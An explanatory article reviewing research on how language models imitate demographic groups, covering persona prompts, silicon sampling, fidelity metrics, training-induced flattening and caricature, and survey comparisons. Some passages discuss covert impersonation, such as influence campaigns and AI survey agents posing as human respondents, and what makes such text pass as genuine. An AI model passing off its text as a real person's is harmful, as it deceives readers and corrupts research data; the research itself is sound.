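# How faithfully language models impersonate demographic groups, and what that means for research and deception

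## Speaking as a member of a group: terms and measures

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. A model normally answers as an AI assistant, but a user can tell it to answer in the first person as somebody else, such as a Black woman, a blind man or a retired veteran. Researchers use this ability to imitate survey respondents. It also lets people post, argue or fill in questionnaires as members of groups they do not belong to. Both uses depend largely on how closely the model's opinions and language match those of real members of the group, which can be measured in more than one way.

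An identity prompt tells a model to answer as a member of a named demographic group. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) told models to "speak from the perspective of" a person with a given identity "living in America", then asked them ordinary questions about topics such as immigration or healthcare. Members of the named group are the in-group, and everyone else is the out-group.

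### From a few facts to a life story

A group label is the shortest description a model can work from. A persona, which describes a real or invented person for the model to answer as, can be much longer. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, wrote personas at four levels of detail. The first version gives only a job, elementary school teacher. The second adds a name and basic demographic facts: Sarah Johnson, a 34-year-old Black woman who works in Atlanta. The third, about 60 words long, includes her education, income, marital status, religion and politics. The fourth adds a biography of roughly 150 words covering her experiences, values and daily routine.

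Some personas are longer still. *Anamnesis* (Yu, Suh and colleagues, 2026) offers researchers a pool of 35,000 invented life histories, each several paragraphs long, from which they can pick a sample with the age, sex or party mix they want. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) bases its personas on interviews with 1,052 real American adults. An automated interviewer talked with each person for about two hours, and the full transcript, about 6,500 words on average, served as the persona.

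A persona's length is a poor guide to how much of it comes from a real person. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), one type of persona starts from four facts (sex, age, education and income), which a language model expands into a biography of 120 to 150 words, including hobbies and a most memorable experience. Everything beyond the four facts comes from the model's own associations with them, unlike the details in an interview transcript, which come from the person interviewed.

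### Open and covert use

Social scientists openly put survey questions to a model in place of a person, creating a simulated respondent. This practice is also called silicon sampling. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, state the assumption behind it, which is that each call to the model counts as an independent draw from the range of answers the persona might give. Researchers may want simulated respondents to test a questionnaire before they pay for human participants, or to guess how people would react to a policy. Market researchers and product testers have similar needs, and companies such as Synthetic Users, Expected Parrot and Artificial Societies sell simulations to them.

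Covert impersonation means presenting a model's text as that of a real member of a group to people who have not been told that a model wrote it. Somebody might claim an identity in an online debate to give an argument more weight, or an influence campaign might post as many invented citizens at once. Another case is the AI survey agent, software built on a language model that fills in a survey while posing as a human participant, perhaps to collect the payment. The prompt may be the same one a social scientist would use, in which case the only difference is that the reader does not know the text came from a model.

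### The right spread and the believable answer

Distributional fidelity is how closely the distribution of a model's answers matches that of a group's answers. Researchers need it when they use a model to learn what the group thinks. The political scientists and computer scientists who introduced silicon sampling used the broader term "algorithmic fidelity", which also covers the relations between people's attitudes and backgrounds. Individual plausibility, which a deceiver needs, is whether a single answer or text could pass as coming from a real member of the group.

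A model can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose that 100 members of a group answer a question about a policy, and that a model with an identity prompt for the same group answers it 100 times:

| Answer | Real members | Model's answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 50 | 90 | 40 |
| Oppose | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Unsure | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The model gets the majority view right, but its distribution is far off. The gaps between the two columns add up to 80 points, and half of that sum, 40 points, is the total variation distance, ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|, where pₖ and qₖ are the shares of people and of model answers that fall on option k. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, describes this distance as the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the two distributions to match. The sum is halved because it counts each move twice,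 as a loss for one option and a gain for another.

A pollster who relied on these answers would report 90% support in a group where the true figure is 50%, and would miss the fifth of the group that is undecided. Yet each of the 100 answers matches one that a real member gives. Someone who read only one of them, in a comment thread or a survey file, would find nothing in the opinion itself to suggest that a machine wrote it.

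Conversely, a model could match the percentages of 50, 30 and 20 exactly but fool no reader, because it opens each answer with the same stilted sentence about its background.

Plausibility also depends on who is judging. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, object to using believability to test simulations, citing psychological research that people more readily believe stereotypes about groups they have little personal experience of. A text that an out-group reader accepts may seem false to a member of the group. The number of texts matters too, since 90 near-identical supportive comments in the same forum might raise suspicion where a single one would not. A deceiver who works at scale therefore needs some of the variety that a researcher needs.

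*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) points out that a model could reproduce every answer in a population, and so match its spread, but assign the answers to the wrong people. This error would not change an overall percentage, but it would ruin a study of who holds which view. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about the links between questions in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*. A model might correctly estimate support for each of two policies and still miss that the people who favour one tend to oppose the other.

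### Flattening, caricature and misportrayal

Within-group flattening means that simulated members of a group differ from each other less than real members do. If you asked 100 retired teachers what they miss about work, some would miss the pupils, others their colleagues or the long summers, and a few would miss nothing. If nearly all of 100 simulated retired teachers miss the pupils, the model has flattened the group, even though each answer is reasonable. The 90–10–0 split above is another example.

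Between-group flattening means that simulated groups differ from each other less than the real groups do. Suppose 70% of rural residents and 40% of city residents support a new road, but the simulated figures are 56% and 54%. If the groups are equal in size, overall support is 55% in both cases, so a researcher who checks only the total will miss the flattening. The total would also be 55% if the model exaggerated the difference (90% rural, 20% city) or swapped the groups (40% rural, 70% city). *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) uses a made-up example of three groups to make the same case for checking separately how large the differences between groups are and which groups they belong to.

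A caricature is a portrayal that exaggerates the traits thought to distinguish a group. For Cheng and colleagues, a caricature must individuate, meaning that it can be told apart from the answer of an unspecified person, and it must exaggerate the group's distinguishing traits at the expense of the topic. A simulated farmer who is asked to recommend a laptop and talks mostly about tractors and the harvest meets both conditions. Mentioning dust or a poor rural connection would not by itself be caricature, because some answers do depend on who is speaking. Some authors use the word more broadly. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, for example, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) count any exaggeration of the differences between countries as caricature.

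Finally, a misportrayal is a portrayal closer to what outsiders say when imitating a group than to what its members say. Suppose researchers ask deaf people to describe an ordinary day, and most write about work, children and a meeting without an interpreter. Hearing people asked to write as if they were deaf dwell on silence and the music they cannot hear. A model that also dwells on silence misportrays the group. To detect misportrayal, researchers need texts both from members and from outsiders imitating them, because a model's text can differ from the members' answers without resembling the outsiders' imitations. A misportrayal need not exaggerate, and it can be as varied as the real answers.

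### Comparing distributions

Like total variation, the Jensen-Shannon divergence treats the answer options as unordered categories. To calculate it, one averages the two distributions, measures how far each departs from that average, and takes the mean of the two results. It can also be pictured as a game in which a coin toss selects the real group or the model, and a player sees one answer drawn from that source and must guess which it was. The divergence measures how much the answer helps, on average. With the usual base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical and the answer gives no clue, to 1, when they share no answers and every answer reveals its source. For the 50–30–20 group and its 90–10–0 imitation, it is about 0.18. Some studies report the square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which here is about 0.42, so readers should check which of the two a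 paper uses before comparing figures.

Neither measure accounts for the order of the options, which matters when the options form a scale. Suppose one model wrongly moves 20 of every 100 answers from "strongly agree" to the next option, "agree", while another moves the same number from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The total variation distance is 20 points in both cases, although the second error is worse.

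Wasserstein distance, also known as earth mover's distance, captures the difference. It treats one distribution as a pile of earth to be reshaped into the other, and multiplies the amount moved by the distance it travels. On a five-point scale, the second model's error is four times the first's. In the policy example, if "unsure" lies between support and opposition, matching the real group means moving 20 of the model's answers one step and another 20 two steps. That makes 60 steps for 100 answers, or an average of 0.6 steps per answer. Many researchers divide the result by the length of the scale, here two steps, which gives 0.3. Options without a natural order, such as political parties, have no steps to count, so total variation suits them better.

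All these measures compare two distributions at a time, so a study with many groups and questions has to combine the results. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) averages the total variation distance across all groups and questions. This average measures how far the simulated groups are from their real counterparts, but not whether the differences between groups have shrunk. To measure that, Chae and colleagues average the countries' distributions into a common centre and calculate how far each country lies from it. They do this for both the human and the simulated data, then divide the simulated figure by the human one. A result below 100% means that the differences have shrunk, and one above 100% means that they have grown. Because they use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, two countries could trade places around the centre without changing the score.

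### Comparing texts

Free-text answers have no fixed categories, so researchers convert them into numbers before comparing them. A separate language model turns each passage into an embedding, which is a list of numbers (1,536 in the system Yao used). Developers train that model so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. Researchers usually measure how similar two texts are by the angle between their points as seen from the origin, where a smaller angle means more similar texts.

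The average distance between all pairs of answers in a set measures how varied they are, so it can be used to test for within-group flattening. To look for misportrayal, Wang and colleagues compared each model answer's distance to the closest answer by a member of the group with its distance to the closest imitation by an outsider. They first deleted explicit identity words such as "woman" so that these words would not decide the result.

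Embeddings capture the subject of a text more reliably than its stance, and two sentences that differ only by a "not" can have similar embeddings. Some researchers therefore also sort each free-text answer into a category, such as a point on a five-point scale, and compare the categories.

### Base models, aligned models and temperature

Developers train a language model in stages, and the stage matters for impersonation. They first train it to predict how a document continues, using a vast amount of text by many kinds of people. This produces a base model, which Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes as a very sophisticated autocomplete engine that must learn to simulate the real and fictional characters who appear in text. Further training, much of it on human preferences, makes the model helpful and inoffensive and settles it into one character, the assistant. Many papers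 call the resulting aligned model "instruction-tuned" or "post-trained".

Base models and aligned models need different prompts. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, gave base models the start of an interview in which the participant had already mentioned a demographic fact, and let them continue it. They directly instructed aligned models to simulate a participant. Without such an instruction, an aligned model tends to remain the assistant. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that two aligned models described themselves as AI when given only the request "Tell me about yourself". Researchers cannot always choose which kind to use, because developers do not release the base versions of the most capable models.

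Grief-Albert and colleagues distinguish two ways to get a distribution out of a model. In emulation, the model answers many times as an individual and the researcher counts the answers. In estimation, the researcher asks the model what percentage of the group would choose each option. Estimation produces no individual answers, so it is of no direct use to an impersonator.

Emulation depends on a setting called sampling temperature. At every step, a model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and the software draws one at random. Before the draw, the software raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If a model gives "support", "oppose" and "unsure" the correct probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. At 0.5 they become 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%, and at 2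 they become 41.5%, 32.2% and 26.3%. As the temperature approaches zero, the model gives the most likely answer every time, and all 100 simulated members support the policy.

A low temperature can make a group's simulated members answer too much alike, even when the model's underlying probabilities are correct. Raising the temperature only partly fixes this. If the model gives "unsure" no probability, no temperature will produce an unsure respondent, and in longer texts a high temperature lets in so many unlikely words that the sentences eventually stop making sense.

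## Why training might distort how a model portrays a group

Temperature reshapes probabilities that a model learns in training, and there are three main arguments for expecting those probabilities to be wrong about a particular group. Most text does not record who wrote it, training may favour the most common answer over less common ones, and the training text over-represents some kinds of writing.

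### Text that does not record its author

A model would need text about immigration that it can connect to blind authors to learn how blind Americans talk about the subject, and Wang and colleagues argue that it rarely gets any. A blind person who comments online about border policy usually has no reason to mention their eyesight, so the model can't connect the comment to blind people. When the words "blind person" appear, the writer may well be a sighted journalist, relative or novelist. An identity prompt uses the same words, so the model may draw on what outsiders write about blind people instead of what blind people write. One model, told to answer as a person with impaired vision, replied that it "may not be able to visually observe the nuances" of the border.

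If this is right, models should be worst at portraying groups whose names appear mostly in other people's writing. Wang and colleagues suggest that white people seldom mention being white because they treat it as the norm, while people of other races do mention their race. Non-binary people and people with impaired vision may be in the same position because they are so often a subject of public discussion.

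*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) provides some direct evidence of how rarely web pages identify their authors. It covers 10.3 million websites that have an "about" page, where one would expect authors to describe themselves. Three-quarters of the sites belonged to organisations. Of the individuals, 78% named a social role such as teacher or photographer, but fewer explicitly stated their race or gender, and the researchers did not try to analyse those statements. A model therefore probably has more self-description to draw on for a photographer than for a Black woman. Even the photographer's opinions are likely to be on a different page from the self-description, and a training set usually treats the two pages as separate documents.

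This argument is incomplete, because authors leave clues to who they are even when they do not say so, such as a name, a dialect or a passing mention of a guide dog. A model predicts text better if it picks up these clues, so it may have learned a good deal about how members of a group write. The group label may just be a poor way to elicit that knowledge. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, since names accompany people's own writing more often than labels do. For Black men and women, the model's answers usually moved closer to those of real members. The method cannot help with groups that names do not identify, such as blind people.

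### Does the training objective erase variety?

Wang and colleagues also argue that the usual training objective, cross-entropy, makes models portray groups as more uniform than they are. For each word in the training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word, and training minimizes the average loss. In their view, this rewards the more likely output and discourages the rest, so that a model portrays one typical woman, for example, and loses the differences between Black women and white women.

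The mathematics does not support this. If a share pₖ of the training text gives answer k, and the model gives that answer probability qₖ, the average loss is

H(p, q) = −Σ pₖ log qₖ = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

H(p) depends only on the text, so training cannot change it. KL(p‖q), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true shares. It is never negative and is zero only when the two match exactly, so the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the whole distribution, including minority answers.

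For the group that splits 50–30–20 between support, opposition and "unsure", a model that gives exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 1.03, using natural logarithms. A model that concentrates on the majority, at 90–9–1, has a loss of 1.70, because the loss is large each time a real answer is one to which the model gave a very low probability. At 90–10–0 the loss is infinite, because the model gives "unsure" a probability of zero.

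Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, use this to limit how far the variety of a model's answers can be from the real group's. They measure how often two independent answers to the same question match, and prove that the model's agreement rate differs from the group's by at most the square root of KL(p‖q). In the example, two real members agree 38% of the time, while two members simulated by the 90–9–1 model agree 82% of the time. If a model's loss is within 0.01 of the minimum, its agreement rate must be within 10 percentage points of the true one, so its answers can't be much more or less varied than the group's.

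They also tested this by training four small open models further on people's answers to three large surveys, using the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Before this training, three of the models typically gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. Beyond roughly 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human rate on all three surveys. Training on the right data therefore restored the groups' variety, even with the loss function that was supposed to flatten them. The fourth model had started close to the human rate and got worse before it recovered, so a small amount of data can do harm.

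Flattening can still have other causes. The guarantee concerns the distribution in the training text, which for a base model is whatever tends to follow a phrase like "as a blind person" on the web. If that text is repetitive, a perfect model will be repetitive too. Real models also fall short of the minimum loss. A view held by 2% of a small group contributes very little to the total loss, so a model with limited capacity may fail to learn it.

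Another cause is predicting each person's most likely answer, which can narrow the range of answers whether or not a language model makes the predictions. If 60% of retired teachers favour a policy, and a researcher knows only that each person is a retired teacher, the best guess for each is "favour", which makes simulated support 100%. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) reports this kind of narrowing in a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees. Its predictions had 72% of the variance of people's real answers, while those of the language models had between 67% and 85%.

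### What later training changes

None of the four models that Wang and colleagues tested was a base model, so their experiments cannot show what pretraining does by itself. The makers of one model, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, had removed moralising examples from its training data, and its answers were still too uniform. But that model had also learned from a set of example responses, which could have narrowed its answers even without the moralising.

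Alignment usually has two main stages. In supervised instruction tuning, developers train the base model on examples of instructions with good responses. In preference training, people or other models score its responses, and the developers adjust it to produce more of the kind that score well. In the usual formulation, the ideal result of preference training is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the probability of response y before this stage, r(y) is its score, and β controls how far the model may move from where it started. Suppose the model begins with the correct 50–30–20 split, and raters like supportive answers enough to make the exponential factor nine times as large for them as for the others. The new split is 90–6–4. More preference data would not correct this, because 90–6–4 is the right solution to the problem that the developers set.

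Training can narrow a model's range of responses even if raters favour no particular opinion. Skobelev and colleagues cite evidence that annotators prefer conventional responses, those to which a base model already gives a high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. If scores rise with the logarithm of that probability, the formula implies that training narrows the distribution exactly as a low temperature does.

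The most direct comparison of base and aligned models is *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested both versions of six open models from Google, Meta and Mistral. Each prompt gave the model an identity and an attitude, such as a gay person who dislikes straight people, and asked for that person's opinion of the other group. Running 450 combinations on all 12 models produced 5,400 answers, which GPT-4o then classified.

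When base and aligned models got the same prompt, about 40% of the aligned models' answers contained moralising and two-thirds contained remarks made as an AI assistant, compared with around 1% or less for base models on both measures. Telling the aligned models not to editorialise or respond as an AI assistant helped, but almost a quarter of their answers still contained such remarks, which would immediately expose an impersonator. Even with this instruction, their answers matched the stated attitude about 60% of the time, against nearly 80% for base models. About a third of the prompts called for dislike of the other group. About a third of the base models' answers were negative about that group, compared with 9% of the aligned models' answers. The differences between base and aligned models were much smaller when the researchers asked about cargo shorts instead of a social group.

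That experiment had no human answers to compare with, so Lyman and colleagues ran a second one that did. They gave the models the backgrounds of 1,322 Americans who had each listed four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans. One small model could not do the task, which left five pairs of base and aligned models. The aligned models mentioned social groups less often than the base models, which brought them closer to the real respondents. Their words were also more positive, but so much so that a positive bias replaced the base models' negative one. They were less extreme too, which took them further from the human answers. The human participants had described Republicans more negatively than Democrats, and this difference nearly disappeared in the aligned models' answers. The researchers conclude that neither version is better for every purpose.

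Alignment therefore seems to remove hostile opinions in particular, which is not quite the same as reducing variety in general. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) measured variety on less contentious subjects. In one task, 150 simulated people went through 199 words, such as "chalk", twice, naming the colour they associated with each. Real people's two answers are closer to each other than to other people's answers, and the size of that difference shows how distinct the individuals are. It averages 15.82 for humans, and no model came close. In a second task, simulated people judged, for example, whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, and the researchers estimated the probability that the population held more than one concept of each animal or politician. Only a few models reached the human level, and none of those were aligned.

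Alignment reduced variety in both tasks, but not by much. In the colour task, it lowered scores by about half a point on average, on a measure where humans score almost 16 and unaligned models already scored far lower. Most of the unaligned models had already been instruction-tuned, so the comparison mainly measures the effect of preference training. All the models had only 7 billion parameters, and most of the preference data came from AI raters, so the effect may differ in larger models trained on human ratings.

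Instruction tuning may cause more of the distortion. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) tested one large model, Llama 3.1 70B, at each stage of a published training recipe, Tulu 3, by having it answer World Values Survey questions as respondents from 12 countries. The base model's answers were too spread out, with a standard deviation 1.22 times that of the human answers. After instruction tuning the ratio was 0.59, and preference training raised it slightly, to 0.64. Instruction tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining but trains on different text, a collection of approved responses that is much narrower than the writing of everybody on the web.

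How much this matters depends on how divided people are on the question. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions on questions from 20 datasets. Where people mostly agreed, tuning improved the match with their answers by as much as 40 points out of 100. The improvement shrank steadily as people became more divided, and tuning made the match worse once the normalised entropy of their answers passed about 0.8. Normalised entropy is 0 when everybody gives the same answer and 1 when all answers are equally common. The 50–30–20 split scores 0.94, so it falls in the range where tuning made the match worse. The comparison favoured the tuned models because they stated percentages for the whole group. In a separate check, such percentages matched people far better than the probabilities behind the models' individual answers.

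### Text that misrepresents the group

A model that matched its training text perfectly would also reproduce the faults in that text. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) looked for such faults by searching 12 collections of text used to train language models for African American Language, a variety of English that many, but not all, African Americans use. It has its own grammatical rules, such as leaving out "is" or "are" in sentences like "he running". An automatic classifier found African American Language in 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in most collections, and in an even smaller share of one limited to educational material.

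The researchers then asked three native speakers with training in linguistics to judge 1,054 texts, mostly from C4, a widely used collection of cleaned web pages. The annotators rated whether each text seemed human-written, whether it had features of the dialect, and whether a native speaker was likely to have written it. They judged 51% of the C4 texts with such features unlikely to have been written by a native speaker.

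That figure does not show that outsiders imitating Black speech wrote half of the material. The annotators thought that 70% of the doubtful texts were not written by a person. The remainder, about 15% of all the texts with dialect features, included posts on forums and from company social media accounts, many of which exaggerated the dialect. The annotators may also have been too suspicious. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, annotators judged 21% of human-written texts to be unnatural or probably not written by a person. The sample was also not random, because the researchers favoured texts that the classifier rated as most likely to contain the dialect.

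Song lyrics are another source of distortion. About 12% of the C4 documents the classifier picked out shared a sequence of at least eight words or word fragments with hip hop lyrics. The lyrics may be authentic, but few people talk that way when they discuss healthcare.

Filtering further changes how a group is represented in the training data. C4's makers removed every page that contained a word on a list of banned terms. Based on counts from Deas and colleagues, this removed about 37% of the documents classified as African American Language but only about 8% of all documents. Leaving out "is" or "are" was the most common dialect feature in those documents before filtering and became much rarer afterwards, which could affect some regions and social classes more than others. The list also removed many texts that the annotators thought stereotyped or inappropriate, so dropping it would have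 drawbacks. Of 16 newer automatic filters, 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the mainstream English associated with white Americans.

Filtering also removes text from other groups unevenly. When Lucy and colleagues applied one common set of filtering rules to the websites they studied, it removed 16% of the sampled pages from counsellors' sites and 42% from jewellery designers' sites. The rates varied less between world regions, from 26% for northern Europe to 31% for eastern Asia.

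### Which distortions better models should cure

The arguments lead to different expectations about larger models trained in the same way:

| Cause | Distortion to expect | Would a larger model help? | What else might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text does not record its author | Misportrayal, especially of groups that outsiders often write about | Little, unless it makes better use of indirect clues | Names, interviews, or data that link authors to their answers |
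| Limited capacity | Rare views and small subgroups go missing | Yes | More training data on those groups |
| Training on approved responses | Within-group flattening, too little hostility | No | Base models, or further training on real survey answers |
| Best guesses from a few facts | Simulated people are too alike | Little | Sampling answers, longer personas based on real people |
| Skewed or filtered text | Exaggerated dialect, missing voices | No, it would copy the skew more exactly | Different text |

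The evidence on model size fits this. Hu and colleagues found that larger models in the same family generally matched people better, but letting a model reason for longer before answering did not help. Scores dropped by about 1 point for gender and 10 for religious practice when models had to simulate a named group instead of a whole population. The researchers chose questions on which groups differ, so the drop is probably smaller on ordinary questions.

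Moving to newer models has not restored the missing variety. In Ziaei's tests, GPT-4o showed 0.58 times the human spread and the later GPT-5.4-mini 0.65 times. No instruction-tuned model reached the human spread.

Training on survey answers is the most promising remedy for within-group flattening, but the results conflict. Ziaei also trained models on survey data, and they became more accurate while their answers grew even more uniform. The most accurate model's answers had only half the spread of human answers, and raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed fewer than 4% of them. Unlike Skobelev and colleagues, Ziaei trained that model with a preference method and tested it on questions absent from its training data. A smaller model trained with ordinary cross-entropy also lost a little variety on the new questions, so the remedy may work best for questions the training data already covers.

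Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, rewarded a model for matching the distribution of answers in each demographic group. Compared with rewarding only correct individual answers, this reduced the Jensen-Shannon divergence by 34.5% on familiar questions and 14.6% on new ones. They warn that a model can score well on this measure while ignoring demographics, so training that reduces flattening within groups could still leave the differences between groups flattened. Because multiple-choice answers contain none of a group's own prose, a model trained on them might also get the group's percentages right but explain its answers the way an outsider would.

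## Survey comparisons within a group: averages and spread

The most direct way to check a simulated group is to give the model a questionnaire that real members of the group have already answered. Closed questions make this easy because people and models choose from the same options, so researchers can compare percentages without interpreting written answers. Since 2023, such comparisons have repeatedly found that models match a group's average answer more closely than the spread of its answers.

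### The first silicon samples

In 2023, Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many* and tested it on GPT-3, a base model OpenAI released in 2020. They used the 2012, 2016 and 2020 waves of the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of the US electorate. For each participant, they wrote a short first-person backstory with facts such as race, gender, age, party, ideology and church attendance. They ended it with the unfinished sentence "In 2016, I voted for" and recorded how likely GPT-3 was to complete it with each candidate's name.

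The Republican vote shares simulated with GPT-3 were close to the real shares among participants: 39.1% against 40.4% in 2012, 43.2% against 47.7% in 2016, and 47.2% against 41.2% in 2020. The tetrachoric correlation between each simulated vote and the vote of the person behind the backstory was 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94 in the three years. This measure treats each yes-or-no answer as a cut-off on a hidden continuous scale and estimates how closely the two scales are related. The match was poor only for pure independents, who lean towards neither party.

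These correlations are less impressive than they look, because the backstories included the person's party and ideology. Most people who call themselves Republicans vote Republican, so a rule based only on party would also predict most votes correctly. That rule could not predict the votes of pure independents, the one group on which GPT-3 did badly.

In a harder test, the researchers gave GPT-3 a participant's answers to 11 questions from the 2016 survey and had it predict the twelfth. They then measured how strongly answers to different questions were related, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for unrelated answers to 1 when one answer determines the other. The mean difference between the human and simulated values was only 0.026.

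The last test measured plausibility. GPT-3 and real people each listed four words to describe Democrats and Republicans, and 2,873 readers judged the lists. The readers thought people had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 59.5% of the human lists and 52.2% of GPT-3's. Argyle and colleagues count this kind of plausibility as part of algorithmic fidelity. They do not require a simulated person to give the same answers as the real person whose backstory it was given, and they did not claim GPT-3 could do this.

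### Which groups models resemble

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) broadened the comparison to 1,498 questions from Pew Research polls and 60 US demographic groups. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and treated the probabilities a model gave to the answer letters as its distribution of opinion. To score a match, they divided the Wasserstein distance between a model's distribution and a group's by the length of the answer scale, then subtracted the result from 1, so a perfect match scores 1.

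Without an identity prompt, all 60 groups were closer to the general public than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change. The base models came closest to people with moderate views and lower incomes, while OpenAI's aligned models came closest to liberal, well-educated people with high incomes. The differences between groups were fairly small, though. For example, the aligned model text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 for liberals and 0.661 for very conservative people.

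All nine models did poorly on people aged 65 or over, widowed people and those who often attend religious services. Santurkar and colleagues point out that almost none of the raters OpenAI described in its account of an earlier aligned model were 65 or over. This may explain part of the mismatch for aligned models, but it cannot explain why the base models did poorly too.

They then tried identity prompts for 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. They worded each prompt in three ways: as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short self-description and as an instruction to pretend. For each question they kept the wording that gave the best match, which a researcher without human data could not do. Even so, the gains were modest. Most groups gained a similar amount, so the groups that a model had matched badly before were still behind the others.

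The answers of text-davinci-003 also had almost no spread. It typically gave more than 99% probability to a single option. Its answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates, without the disagreement among real liberals. Its approval rating for Joe Biden, for example, was over 99%. All nine models are now obsolete, and newer ones may resemble different groups.

### Good averages, misleading relationships

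A team of political scientists next checked whether simulated answers would support the analyses their field runs on survey data. They had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) answer 30 times as each of 7,530 participants in the 2016 and 2020 ANES. The personas included age, gender, race, education, income, marital status, party, ideology, voter registration and interest in politics. ChatGPT rated 16 groups, including Democrats, Muslims and immigrants, on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

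ChatGPT's average ratings ranked the groups from coldest to warmest in largely the same order as people's did, and every simulated average was within one standard deviation of the human average. That is a lenient standard, because people's ratings vary widely. ChatGPT's ratings varied much less than people's, especially for racial and religious groups.

A researcher who plans a study using simulated answers that vary too little may recruit too few people. Suppose the study tests whether the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party has grown since 2012, when it averaged 47.4 points. The number of participants needed rises with the square of the standard deviation and falls with the square of the change. The change was 7.8 points and the standard deviation 31.4 in the human data, compared with 12.5 and 16.1 in the simulated data. For a 99% chance of detecting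 the change, a researcher who relied on ChatGPT would recruit 33 people, but based on the human data, the study would need nearly ten times as many.

The team also ran regressions, which estimate how a rating changes with one characteristic, such as education, when the others stay the same. In 48% of cases the estimate from the simulated data differed significantly from the human one, and in 32% of those it had the opposite sign. So about 15% of all the estimates would have led a researcher to the opposite of the correct conclusion. Estimates for ideology were the most accurate, and those for most demographic traits were much less accurate.

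The prompt and the date also affected the results. Personas with only political facts did about as well as full ones, but leaving politics out greatly increased the errors for politically charged groups. The team ran one prompt in April, June and July 2023. The April and June answers were similar, but in July, after OpenAI updated the model on 25 June, the coldest ratings were warmer and the warmest somewhat cooler. Someone who repeated a simulated survey to track public opinion could easily mistake the effect of such an update for a change in people's views.

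### When an identity prompt makes the match worse

In the tests by Santurkar and colleagues, an identity prompt usually moved a model's answers slightly closer to those of the group it named. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) show in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* that such a prompt can also move the answers further away. They tested 23 publicly downloadable models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters, none of which is among the strongest current models.

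People and models rated how polite a work email was, how intimate a tweet was or how offensive a Reddit comment was, each on a five-point scale. None of the questions were about political opinions. The human ratings covered 7,210 texts and came from 971 people of known gender, age, race and education.

One of the offensiveness examples shows why the researchers compared whole distributions. Of the four men who rated it, two chose the second-lowest point on the scale and two the middle. Of the four women, two chose the lowest point, "not offensive at all", one the middle and one the highest. The averages are identical, but the women disagreed far more. Llama 70B, told to answer as a woman, gave the lowest point 84% probability, though only half of the women had chosen it. Four people are too few to represent women in general, and the texts have about six ratings each, so the results are meaningful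 only when averaged over many texts.

The researchers used the same score as Santurkar and colleagues to measure how closely each model matched a group's ratings with and without the identity prompt, then took the difference. For base models, the prompt improved the match in 10 of 11 cases. For the 12 aligned models, the average effect was close to zero because gains for some groups offset losses for others. The prompt moved aligned models closer to white people, men, people with a college degree and people with no more than a high school education. It moved them further from Black people, Asian people, women and people with graduate degrees.

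Black people had the largest average loss, at 0.033. On offensiveness their loss was 0.074, equivalent to moving 30 of every 100 answers one step further from the group's real ratings. For Black women it was 0.087.

The next table shows why the prompts did harm. For each group, it lists how far the group's offensiveness ratings were from the average of all raters and how far the prompt moved the models' ratings, both as percentages of the scale's length.

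| Group | Real difference from average | Shift in aligned models |
|---|---|---|
| White people | −1.8 | −2.6 |
| Black people | +5.2 | +8.0 |
| Asian people | −0.3 | +1.0 |
| Men | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Women | +0.3 | +3.9 |

Women rated the comments almost exactly as offensive as the average rater did, but models told to answer as women rated them as more offensive. Black raters did rate the comments as more offensive than average, and models told to answer as Black people exaggerated the difference by about half. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that such prompts evoke a stereotype of the group.

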